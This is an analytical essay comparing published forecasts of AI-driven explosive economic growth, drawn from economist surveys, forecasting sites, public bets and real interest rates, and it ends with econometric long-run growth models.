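Published probabilities of very fast growth run from under 1% to about 80%. Some of that range is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters answered questions about different places, growth rates and dates. Many of the best-known forecasts don't include a probability.

### Forecasts without probabilities

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30 points.

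The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI can affect 20% of US tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so saves 27% of labour costs. Under these assumptions, AI changes 4.6% of all tasks and raises total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

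The twelve low estimates are only partly independent. The estimates for the European Central Bank and the IMF both use Acemoglu's framework, and the Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption from two other entries on the list.

The two high estimates come from models of a different kind of AI. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which machines learn to do every task within 20 years, and growth reached about 18% a year. The 30% estimate is the default result of GATE, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. If the highest forecast is GATE's default result, that gap partly reflects comparing a prediction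 about modest automation with a simulation that its lead author doesn't treat as a prediction.

People at AI companies often name high rates too. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. They also quote an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that mentions 30% a year and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, although two doublings in a decade would require only 15% a year, and one would require 7%. None of these statements includes a probability, and the word "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

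### What economists and AI experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities as well as best guesses. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The results mostly combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, which may be why only about one in forty of the economists and AI experts invited are in the sample. Only two of the economists were among those the researchers had classed as well known.

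Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
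- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely anyone uses it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%.

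Despite expecting this much progress, the median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. That is slightly above most official and private forecasts for the next few years, which are close to 2%. When the economists assumed the rapid scenario, their median rose to 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050.

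The typical economist surveyed thinks machines that outperform people at most tasks would add about one percentage point to growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists cited slow adoption, slow construction, ageing populations and trade wars as drags on growth. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth.

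The survey interface displayed historical growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept people's forecasts too close to past growth rates. The low response rate could also have skewed the sample, but it is hard to say in which direction. Giving more weight to the kinds of economist who were less likely to respond made little difference.

The estimates of AI progress may also have gone out of date quickly. In February 2026, another panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The two panels contained different people, so the timing may not explain the whole difference. Their growth forecasts were much more alike. The second panel's median economist expected growth of 4% in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, half a percentage point more than the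 first panel's.

### How much probability they give to double-digit growth

Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, the values they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for 2045–2049 was 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves to roughly estimate the probability that each group assigns to average growth above 10%.

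| US growth in 2045–2049 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 90th percentile | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Chance of more than 10% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Median forecast, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 90th percentile, rapid scenario | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Chance of more than 10%, rapid scenario | 5.0% | 10.4% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

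The probabilities of double-digit growth shown for the AI experts are probably too low, because the researchers capped growth at 10% to limit the influence of extreme forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of 10% or more, which implies at least a 50% chance of growth that high. Those experts alone should contribute about 12.5 percentage points to the combined probability, more than the 10.4% total in the table.

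The AI experts' forecasts also varied widely. Even without assuming the rapid scenario, about a quarter of them thought there was at least a 10% chance of growth reaching 10% a year in the late 2040s. About a quarter of economists thought there was at least a 10% chance of growth reaching 6.9% a year in the same period.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they broke down the variance in their economists' forecasts. For growth in 2025–2029, 79% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario. Another 16% came from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. The rest came from each economist's uncertainty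 about which scenario would happen. The figures for 2045–2049 are similar.

Disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is matters little to these growth forecasts because most of the economists think such progress would have a small effect. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, that gap of 13 percentage points changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. For someone who thinks it would raise growth from 3% to 30%, the same gap would change expected growth by 3.6 points.

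The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues note that people may have imagined different AI abilities within the same scenario. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two economists could agree about AI in that year but expect very different AI in 2045. The method would count the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics.

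Both conclusions can still be right, because they concern different sets of forecasts. Cunningham compared published estimates that make very different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes it changes 4.6% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume it eventually does all of them. Karger and colleagues gave every forecaster the same descriptions of AI, and the forecasts still differed widely.

### Two forecasters who assume the same AI

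*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author. They also assumed AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do now, and asked whether growth would then reach at least ten times its average over the past century and stay there for a decade. They took this to mean growth of roughly 20% a year.

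Besiroglu gave explosive growth a probability of 65% if such AI is developed, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, with most of that near the bottom of the explosive range. Besiroglu also thought there was about an 80% chance of such AI this century. Multiplying Besiroglu's two estimates gives about a 52% chance of explosive growth without assuming that such AI is developed, provided that growth that fast is impossible without the AI and has time to follow its development.

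Clancy's case rests on past automation, which left growth unchanged. Suppose invention requires many different tasks, all essential, and each takes 1% more hours every year because innovation gets harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and people move to the remaining ones, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

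Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth probably requires faster or complete automation, but he expects AI to bring that about. Earlier machines did small parts of a job and forced firms to reorganise around them, whereas an AI with the full range of human abilities could take over many tasks at once. He thinks automation could raise output tenfold to a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. Over thirty years, though, a tenfold rise is only 8% a year and a hundredfold rise about 17%, so his argument holds only if the transition is faster or the gain is near the top of his range.

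Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the transition. AI might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data it needs. Crops take time to grow, many professions require a licence, and rival advertisers could use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu replies that a rich economy could run many experiments at once, for example by launching a hundred rocket designs instead of one a year. Clancy fairly considers such answers speculative, but his own list is no more certain, and people could remove several of the obstacles on it if enough money were at stake.

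At the end of the debate, Besiroglu suggested that a reasonable probability lies between 25% and 75%, which still excludes Clancy's estimate. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu, in their review of the arguments for explosive growth, gave roughly even odds that it happens by 2100. That estimate also assumes that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

### What forecasting websites show

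Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part into a community estimate. Several of its questions are directly about growth of 30%. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), people forecast whether the world economy will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In October 2025, 174 people had answered, and the community estimate was 58%. In January 2025 it was 60%, and Metaculus showed the middle half of individual answers running from 32% to 79%.

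Other questions make no assumption about AI. On Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), the median forecast for the first year of growth above 30% is January 2055. On another question, forecasters gave a 43% chance that world output will double within some four-year period before 2050, which would require average growth of 19% a year.

These estimates are not very consistent with each other. The answers about the first year of 30% growth give a 25% chance that it comes before the end of 2035. But in December 2024, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, about an economist's bet against such growth before 2043, implied a chance of only about 16%, when the later deadline should make the chance at least as high. Newer estimates conflict even more. On a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*,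 the median for the highest growth rate of the whole century was 11.3% in June 2026. That implies less than an even chance of a year of 30% growth before 2100, but the answers about the first such year give it an even chance by 2055.

The most likely reason is that different people answered at different times, and often only a few did. Only 37 people had answered the question about Caplan's bet. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* asks about world growth after artificial general intelligence arrives. In October 2024, 25 people had answered it, with a median of 9.3%. By June 2026, 35 people had answered, and the median was 6%. This is a large change for a question about the distant future, and ten more forecasters may have been enough to cause it.

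Metaculus is mainly useful as evidence that many interested forecasters take explosive growth seriously. People who choose to answer questions about AI and growth may be unusually inclined to expect both. Their near-term forecasts are more moderate, with an estimate of 4.4% for world growth in 2030 and a 25% chance that it exceeds 6%. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is December 2052, but forecasters give a 20% chance to dates after 2170.

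### Comparing the forecasts

Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so her forecasts of when it will arrive are also growth forecasts. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives her probabilities as about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. In July 2025, the price in a small play-money market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, implied a 45% chance of such growth before 2043.

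| Date | Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Assumption about AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | Cotra | AI makes the world economy grow 20–30% a year | 2050 | None | About 50% |
| By 2021 | Cotra | The same | 2100 | None | About 80% |
| 2023 | Besiroglu | Ten times past growth, for a decade | None | Does most or all human tasks | 65% |
| 2023 | Clancy | The same | None | The same | 10–20% |
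| 2023 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth | 2100 | Can broadly replace labour | About 50% |
| Dec 2024 | Metaculus | A year of world growth above 30% | 2043 | None | 16% |
| July 2025 | Play-money market | The same | 2043 | None | 45% |
| Oct 2025 | Metaculus | The same | 2055 | None | 50% |
| Oct 2025 | Metaculus | A year of world growth of at least 30% | 15 years after human-level AI | Reaches human level | 58% |
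| Oct 2025 | Metaculus | World output doubles in four years | 2050 | None | 43% |
| Early 2026 | Economists in Karger and colleagues | US growth averages over 10% | 2045–2049 | None | 0.9% |
| Early 2026 | The same economists | The same | 2045–2049 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 5% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | A year of world growth above 11.3% | 2100 | None | 50% |

Most rows can't be compared directly, because some are about the world and others about the United States, and the time the growth has to last varies from one year to ten. The economists' figures also cover only five particular years, so they exclude a growth explosion that began and ended in the 2030s or one that started in 2060.

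Assumptions about AI make the largest difference. A probability that assumes human-level AI has to be multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives in time. If someone accepts the Metaculus estimate of 58% but gives human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, their probability of 30% growth by 2075 with human-level AI is at most about 29%, plus a little for AI that arrives after 2060 and takes effect quickly.

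Only two rows cover the same event by the same date, with probabilities of 16% and 45%. Both forecasts had few participants, so the gap illustrates how unreliable small groups are on questions like this.

Differences in wording can't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The rapid scenario is close to what Clancy and Besiroglu assumed, because AI in that scenario beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists who assumed the rapid scenario gave a 5% chance to growth averaging above 10% in the late 2040s. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance to growth about twice as fast, lasting twice as long, though with no deadline. A disagreement that large must be about how an economy would respond to such AI.

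### How the wording affects small probabilities

The Karger survey didn't include a question about the probability of 30% growth. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist's answers for the three percentiles were 1%, 3.5% and 7%. The researchers fitted bell-shaped curves to growth forecasts. On a curve through the upper two of these points, 30% growth is almost ten standard deviations above the median and has a probability of less than one in a billion billion. But the same answers are consistent with a much higher probability, because an economist who gave a 5% chance to growth above 30%, and another 5% to growth between 7% and 30%, would also have reported 7% as the 90th percentile.

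Averages over long periods are even less informative. For *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed experts about growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100. Their main results have a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If output per person grew by 30% in one year and 2.1% in all the others, the 90-year average would be only 2.4%. A whole decade at 30% would make it about 4.9%. On a bell curve with the survey's median and standard deviation, the chance of an average at least that high is about 0.6%.

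That figure suggests that growth specialists considered a long period of explosive growth very unlikely, but it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The experts also answered years before current AI systems existed, and their knowledge of past growth doesn't make them experts on future machines.

Questions that only ask people to agree or disagree provide even less information. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls prominent economists, and one poll asked whether they agreed with a statement about AI's effect on growth over ten years. Nordhaus disagreed. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, answered "uncertain" but commented that AI would most likely lead to a very substantial increase in growth rates eventually, perhaps after more than ten years. The poll's totals count him only as uncertain and leave out this view.

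Reporting a group's median can also hide the people who expect something extreme. If six forecasters give an event 1% and four give it 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 16.6%. A median can also hide extreme outcomes within a single forecast. On Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020), the median in January 2025 was $348 trillion, but there was a one-in-four chance of more than $1,115 trillion, which is more than three times the median.

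A mean has the opposite weakness, because a few careless or overconfident answers can raise it a lot. Weighting people by their past accuracy would help, but nobody has a record of predicting unprecedented economic change decades ahead. Superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical tournaments that ran for a few years. Even a long record would be a weak test of small probabilities. If someone gave 5% to each of twenty unrelated events and every estimate was right, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them happened. If the true chance of each was 1%, that figure would be 82%, so seeing none of them happen would barely help to tell whether the true chance was 5% or 1%.

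## What do bets and interest rates imply?

Bets and investments may be better evidence of what people believe than survey answers, because bettors and investors lose money if they are wrong and survey respondents don't. But turning a bet or an interest rate into a probability requires an assumption about how much an extra dollar would be worth to people in a booming economy.

### The 2026 wager

In August 2026, five people agreed on the social network X to bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of three separate bets, each at 4:1. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth in separate bets against Andrew Ho, who staked $200,000 in total. Altogether, $60,000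 is staked on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

The fast-growth side wins if output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds. An economy that shrinks by 15% and then recovers fully has grown by almost 18% from its low point, but none of that growth counts towards the bet. Another clause counts only human beings as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Otherwise, a surge in the number of digital workers could lower measured output per person even while total output was growing very fast.

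The bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports a qualifying quarter. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the outcome depends on the bureau's third estimate. This rule could matter because in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total US output grows by 15.4% in 2030. Growth per person would be slightly lower, almost exactly at the threshold.

The bet may have grown since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), citing the economist Arnold Kling, reported in November that Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. It also placed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. The terms document names neither man and gives Moll's stake as $40,000. A second bet of $10,000 against $40,000 would explain the new totals, but no published terms confirm it.

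### Bets on the 2040s

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, made two similar bets in 2023, both at 4:1 odds. Bryan Caplan gives the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins his bet with Caplan if real gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. He wins his bet with Ted Sanders under the same condition, or if world energy consumption rises that much in a year.

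Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks to prevent such growth and considers the political ones especially hard to overcome. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But Barnett needs only 30% growth to win the bet, so Caplan exaggerates the growth he is betting against.

The stakes in both bets are set in shares. If Caplan loses to Barnett, he will owe the current value of $2,000 invested in July 2023 in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and if Barnett loses, he will owe the same for $500. The stakes with Sanders are twice as large. Caplan uses shares because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum by 2043.

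Caplan describes another of his bets in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year. If the world economy grew by 30% in one year and 3% in the other nineteen, output would rise only 2.3-fold, so Barnett would win his bet and Karnofsky would lose his. Karnofsky also wins if a catastrophe halves output, so the bet is a poor guide to the chance of fast growth alone.

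### Why 4:1 odds don't mean 20%

The terms of the 2026 wager give the implied probability of fast growth as 20%, the probability at which someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even in dollars on average. But people care about what the dollars are worth to them, and an extra dollar is usually worth less to someone richer.

Suppose a dollar is worth a fraction k as much to a bettor in a fast-growth world as in a slow-growth one. If p is the probability of fast growth, the bet breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

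4kp = 1 − p

p = 1/(1 + 4k)

| Value of a dollar in a fast-growth world (k) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

Log utility, a common assumption, means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The right k therefore depends on how much richer the boom makes the bettor. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, so someone who lives on wages would have a k of about 1 and break even at 20%. Someone who lives on capital income, which is 81% higher in that scenario, would have a k of 0.55 and break even at 31%.

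The same formula applies to the sceptics, who would be paying out dollars that had become less valuable to them. With k at 0.5, accepting the bet shows that MacAskill's probability is above a third and Moll's is below it, but not by how much. Moll describes growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely, which is more informative about his view than the odds are.

Betting shares instead of money can correct for k. If shares are worth m times as much in the fast-growth world as in the slow one, the break-even probability becomes 1/(1 + 4km). When people are twice as rich and shares are worth twice as much, km is 1, and odds of 4:1 again imply a probability of 20%. However, shares may not rise in proportion to wealth. The 2026 bettors instead linked their stakes to consumer prices, which protects the winner against inflation but not against valuing the money less because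 they are richer.

There is also a risk that the winner won't be paid. The 2026 bet has no escrow, so payment depends on the loser's honour and reputation, and Ho could owe $200,000. If k is 0.5 and a fast-growth bettor expects only an 80% chance of being paid after winning, the break-even probability rises from 33% to 38%. Caplan's bet with Barnett is cancelled if either of them dies before it settles. This wouldn't affect the odds if death were equally likely with or without explosive growth. But if AI that causes explosive growth might also kill people, Barnett is less likely to collect than the probability of explosive growth alone would suggest.

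MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or preventing catastrophes. For him, k partly depends on how much good such a charity could do with an extra dollar during a boom. If rapid growth made the work more urgent, k could be above 1, which would put the break-even below 20%. It could also be far below 1 if these charities already had plenty of money.

Few people have made these bets, and they are not a random sample. A bet needs two people who disagree, and someone whose probability is near the break-even point has little to gain from taking either side. Some people may also bet partly to draw attention to their views. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* judges that both sides of the 2026 wager are sincere, and its author would side with Moll. Even so, sincere bets between a few people at odds they negotiated are much weaker evidence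 than the price in a large market.

No large prediction market covers this question. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he regularly looks for a long-term market on advanced AI or very fast growth and finds almost nothing. The best one he knew of was on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. He doesn't count Metaculus as a prediction market because its forecasters have no money at stake.

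### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Halperin instead looks at the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (the return on loans after inflation) would be much higher if investors expected AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer, and no reason to save for a time when they expect to be dead. Lenders would therefore demand a higher rate.

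When future growth is certain, the textbook formula is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and ρ measures impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting. The last constant, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and log utility sets it to 1. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The values of γ that economists usually use run from 0.5 to 5, so the rate for 30% growth could be anywhere from 16% to 151%.

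The effect of a mere chance of fast growth depends on k again. Take log utility, impatience of 1% and normal growth of 2%. Someone who lends a dollar for a year then wants back 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302 dollars, a real rate of about 3.0%. Now suppose that there is a probability p of a boom in which the repaid dollars are worth only k times as much. The lender wants

1 + r = 1.0302 / (1 − p(1 − k))

If growth in the boom is 30%, k is 1.02/1.30, or 0.785. With p at 10%, the denominator is 0.978 and the real rate is 5.3%. Using expected growth of 4.8% would give a rate of 5.8%. The correct rate is lower because a dollar matters more to the lender if the boom doesn't come, so that case gets more weight.

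Extinction has a much larger effect, because repayment is worth nothing to lenders who have died, so k is zero. A 10% chance of extinction within the year, with normal growth otherwise, would raise the real rate to 14.5%.

### Evidence from past growth

Researchers had struggled to confirm that higher expected growth raises real interest rates, partly because they had to estimate how much inflation investors expected. Many used recent inflation as their estimate, which can differ from expected inflation. In September 2023, US inflation over the past year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the next year. Chow and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. They also combined ordinary bonds with professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

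In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is limited because only a few decades of data exist and the periods overlap heavily. But real rates also tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and to rise when those expectations rose. Chow and colleagues tested whether expectations caused the change in rates by using news of valuable patents, which can raise growth expectations for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates, and found that the link still held.

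All of this evidence comes from small changes in expected growth. In their main comparison, Chow and colleagues excluded cases where forecasts of long-run growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to limit the effect of outliers. Including those cases didn't change the direction of the results, and most of the results remained statistically significant. The evidence makes it likely that higher expected growth raises real rates, but it can't show how much they would rise if investors expected 30% growth.

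Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a measure of expectations because faster growth can push share prices up or down. It raises companies' future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction also lowers share prices. For the same reasons, the shares in Barnett's bets might not fully correct for k.

### What current yields can rule out

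Ten-year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the US government's inflation-linked bonds, yielded 2.95% in early December 2026, according to Lange (2026) in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. Thirty-year TIPS also yielded about 2.95% in late September. Kotok (2026) writes in *The Scott Bessent Trade* that investors had not seen real yields near 3% on long bonds for 25 years.

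Both yields are very close to the 3.0% that the one-year example gives with no chance of a boom. But a long bond's yield is an average over its whole life, so a boom near the end affects it much less than a boom next year affects a one-year loan. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 2% growth in normal years. Growth may rise to 30% for the last three of the next ten years in the middle column, and for the last ten of the next thirty years in the right-hand column.

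| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 11.7% |

If investors thought there was a 50% chance of a boom within ten years, the ten-year yield should be about twice as high as it is. Current yields are good evidence that the investors who hold most of the money in the bond market don't think a boom is that likely. Yields are much weaker evidence against smaller probabilities, because a 10% chance of the boom would add only about half a percentage point to the ten-year yield and a third of a point to the thirty-year yield. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add about one point to the ten-year yield.

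Ordinary movements in yields can hide effects of that size. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

The 3.0% baseline is also uncertain. Ten-year real yields were below zero in 2021, although few people expected the US economy to shrink for a decade. Yields have since risen by more than three percentage points, about the increase the table gives for a 50% chance of a boom. Someone who thinks the normal real rate is close to zero could conclude that investors now expect a lot of growth from AI. Ruling that out would require another explanation for the rise.

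### Other reasons for rates to move

The rise in yields has other possible explanations. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year US yields between late February and late September 2026 was in real yields, not expected inflation. Government borrowing and central bank policy both affect real yields. The Treasury has also been buying back some of its long-term bonds, which tends to lower their yields. However, Kotok reports that a buyback of up to $6 billion failed in September because too few investors offered to sell.

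AI can also raise interest rates without causing explosive growth. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*, discusses whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could push up rates, because technology companies would borrow much of it. They might borrow that much because they expected high profits, even if the economy never grew by more than 5% a year.

Chow and colleagues use long-term rates partly to reduce this kind of noise. A central bank that keeps real rates too high slows growth for a few years, which is the opposite of the relation they are looking for. This effect fades as prices and wages adjust. But heavy government or corporate borrowing can last much longer, so using long-term rates doesn't remove its effect.

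### Who would gain, and who is trading

The gains from explosive growth might go to a small number of people. Most savers would then have no reason to save less, and those who feared for their jobs would save more. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of losing half their income to AI next year and otherwise expects it to grow by 2%. With log utility and a 1% annual rate of time preference, this person would keep lending until the real interest rate fell below −6.7%.

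Chow and colleagues considered models in which people can't insure against personal misfortune, and the people who most want to save set the interest rate. Personal risk lowers the rate, but in the simplest version, a rise in expected growth still raises it by as much as it would without that risk. That version assumes that a person's risk doesn't depend on how the whole economy is doing. If the boom itself puts people out of work, the assumption fails, and the most worried savers could keep rates low even if many investors expected explosive growth. Chow and colleagues accept that rates could fall if people expect growth to help them in some futures and hurt them in others. This seems to be the most serious objection to inferring from low rates that fast growth is unlikely.

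They also accept that rates might not respond if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases k would stay near 1, and 4:1 odds in a bet would imply a probability close to 20% after all. The prospect of extinction would raise rates in every model they considered, so neither exception applies to it.

Another objection is that few investors have thought seriously about explosive growth. But the idea has at least reached mainstream commentators. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, quotes the writer Matt Yglesias as saying that if AI's future were all or nothing, bond rates would "go to the moon", since nobody would lend at 5% if either they wouldn't be repaid or stocks would soar. In November the ten-year Treasury yield, before subtracting inflation, was about 5%.

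Chow and colleagues reply that most people don't need to foresee the boom, as long as traders in financial markets do. A few well-funded traders could profit by betting that bond prices will fall. If the thirty-year real yield rose from 3.0% to 5.1%, the table's level for a 50% chance of a boom, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment after thirty years would lose about 45% of its value. Someone who had bet against the bond would make a lot of money without waiting for the boom.

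But the trade pays before the boom only if other investors change their minds, and until then the trader has to cover any losses. A small group of believers may not have enough money to move a market as large as the one for US government debt. Those who expect extinction have even less incentive to trade, because they would have to collect and spend their profits before it happened.

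## How can conflicting models be combined into one probability?

Statistical forecasts fitted to data since 1900 put the chance of explosive growth this century close to zero, while Roodman's curve makes it almost certain. Someone who takes both seriously can weight the two probabilities and average them. But the average is no more reliable than the weights, and it can be badly wrong if the models share evidence or if one of them excludes explosive growth by assumption.

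### Forecasts from modern data

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, forecast income per person for the next century from the records of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. In their model, each country drifts slowly around a common trend, which for past years is close to the average of the rich countries. Leaving out short-run ups and downs, the trend grows at the rate

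g = μ + u

where μ is a constant and u is a deviation that can last for generations. They assume that half of any deviation takes between 50 and 150 years to fade.

Their median forecast is that world income per person grows by 2.0% a year over 100 years, with about a two-in-three chance of an average between 1.1% and 3.0%. After a century, people would be about three times as rich at the lower rate and nineteen times as rich at the higher one. For single countries over 50 years, the ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the actual growth rate typically span five percentage points.

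The width of the range depends largely on how far u can deviate, and the data contain so little information about this that Müller and colleagues had to choose plausible values. The range widened to between 0.7% and 3.1% when they made the assumed deviations 50% larger, and narrowed to between 1.5% and 2.9% when they halved them.

Even the widest range is far below 30%, but this is hardly evidence against explosive growth, because growth in the model always returns to μ. The model would forecast constant long-run growth even from data in which growth was plainly accelerating. Davidson points out that it could produce explosive growth only if μ had been very high all along and u had happened to cancel it out for more than a century. With an average of about 2% and a standard deviation of about 1 point, 30% growth is over 25 standard deviations away. Davidson suspects that a model able to represent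 acceleration, fitted to the same modern data, would give explosive growth a small probability, but not such a tiny one.

Most other long-range projections have the same limitation. Forecasters usually assume that technology in the leading countries will keep improving at its recent average rate, then calculate how fast poorer countries will catch up. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, found that existing studies generally project that world growth per person will keep slowing. Because these studies rely on much the same data and assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

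Economists have forecasting methods that allow for sudden changes, or "breaks". Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, allowed for new breaks during the forecast period and estimated their size and frequency from past ones. For US Treasury bill rates, this worked better than methods that ignored breaks, especially over long periods. But the method depends on data from past breaks, and growth in the richest countries since 1900 includes nothing like a tenfold rise. Finding one means going back to the industrial revolution and relying on the disputed older data. Chevillon (2008), citing the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry, sees no hope of making a forecasting model systematically robust to future breaks.

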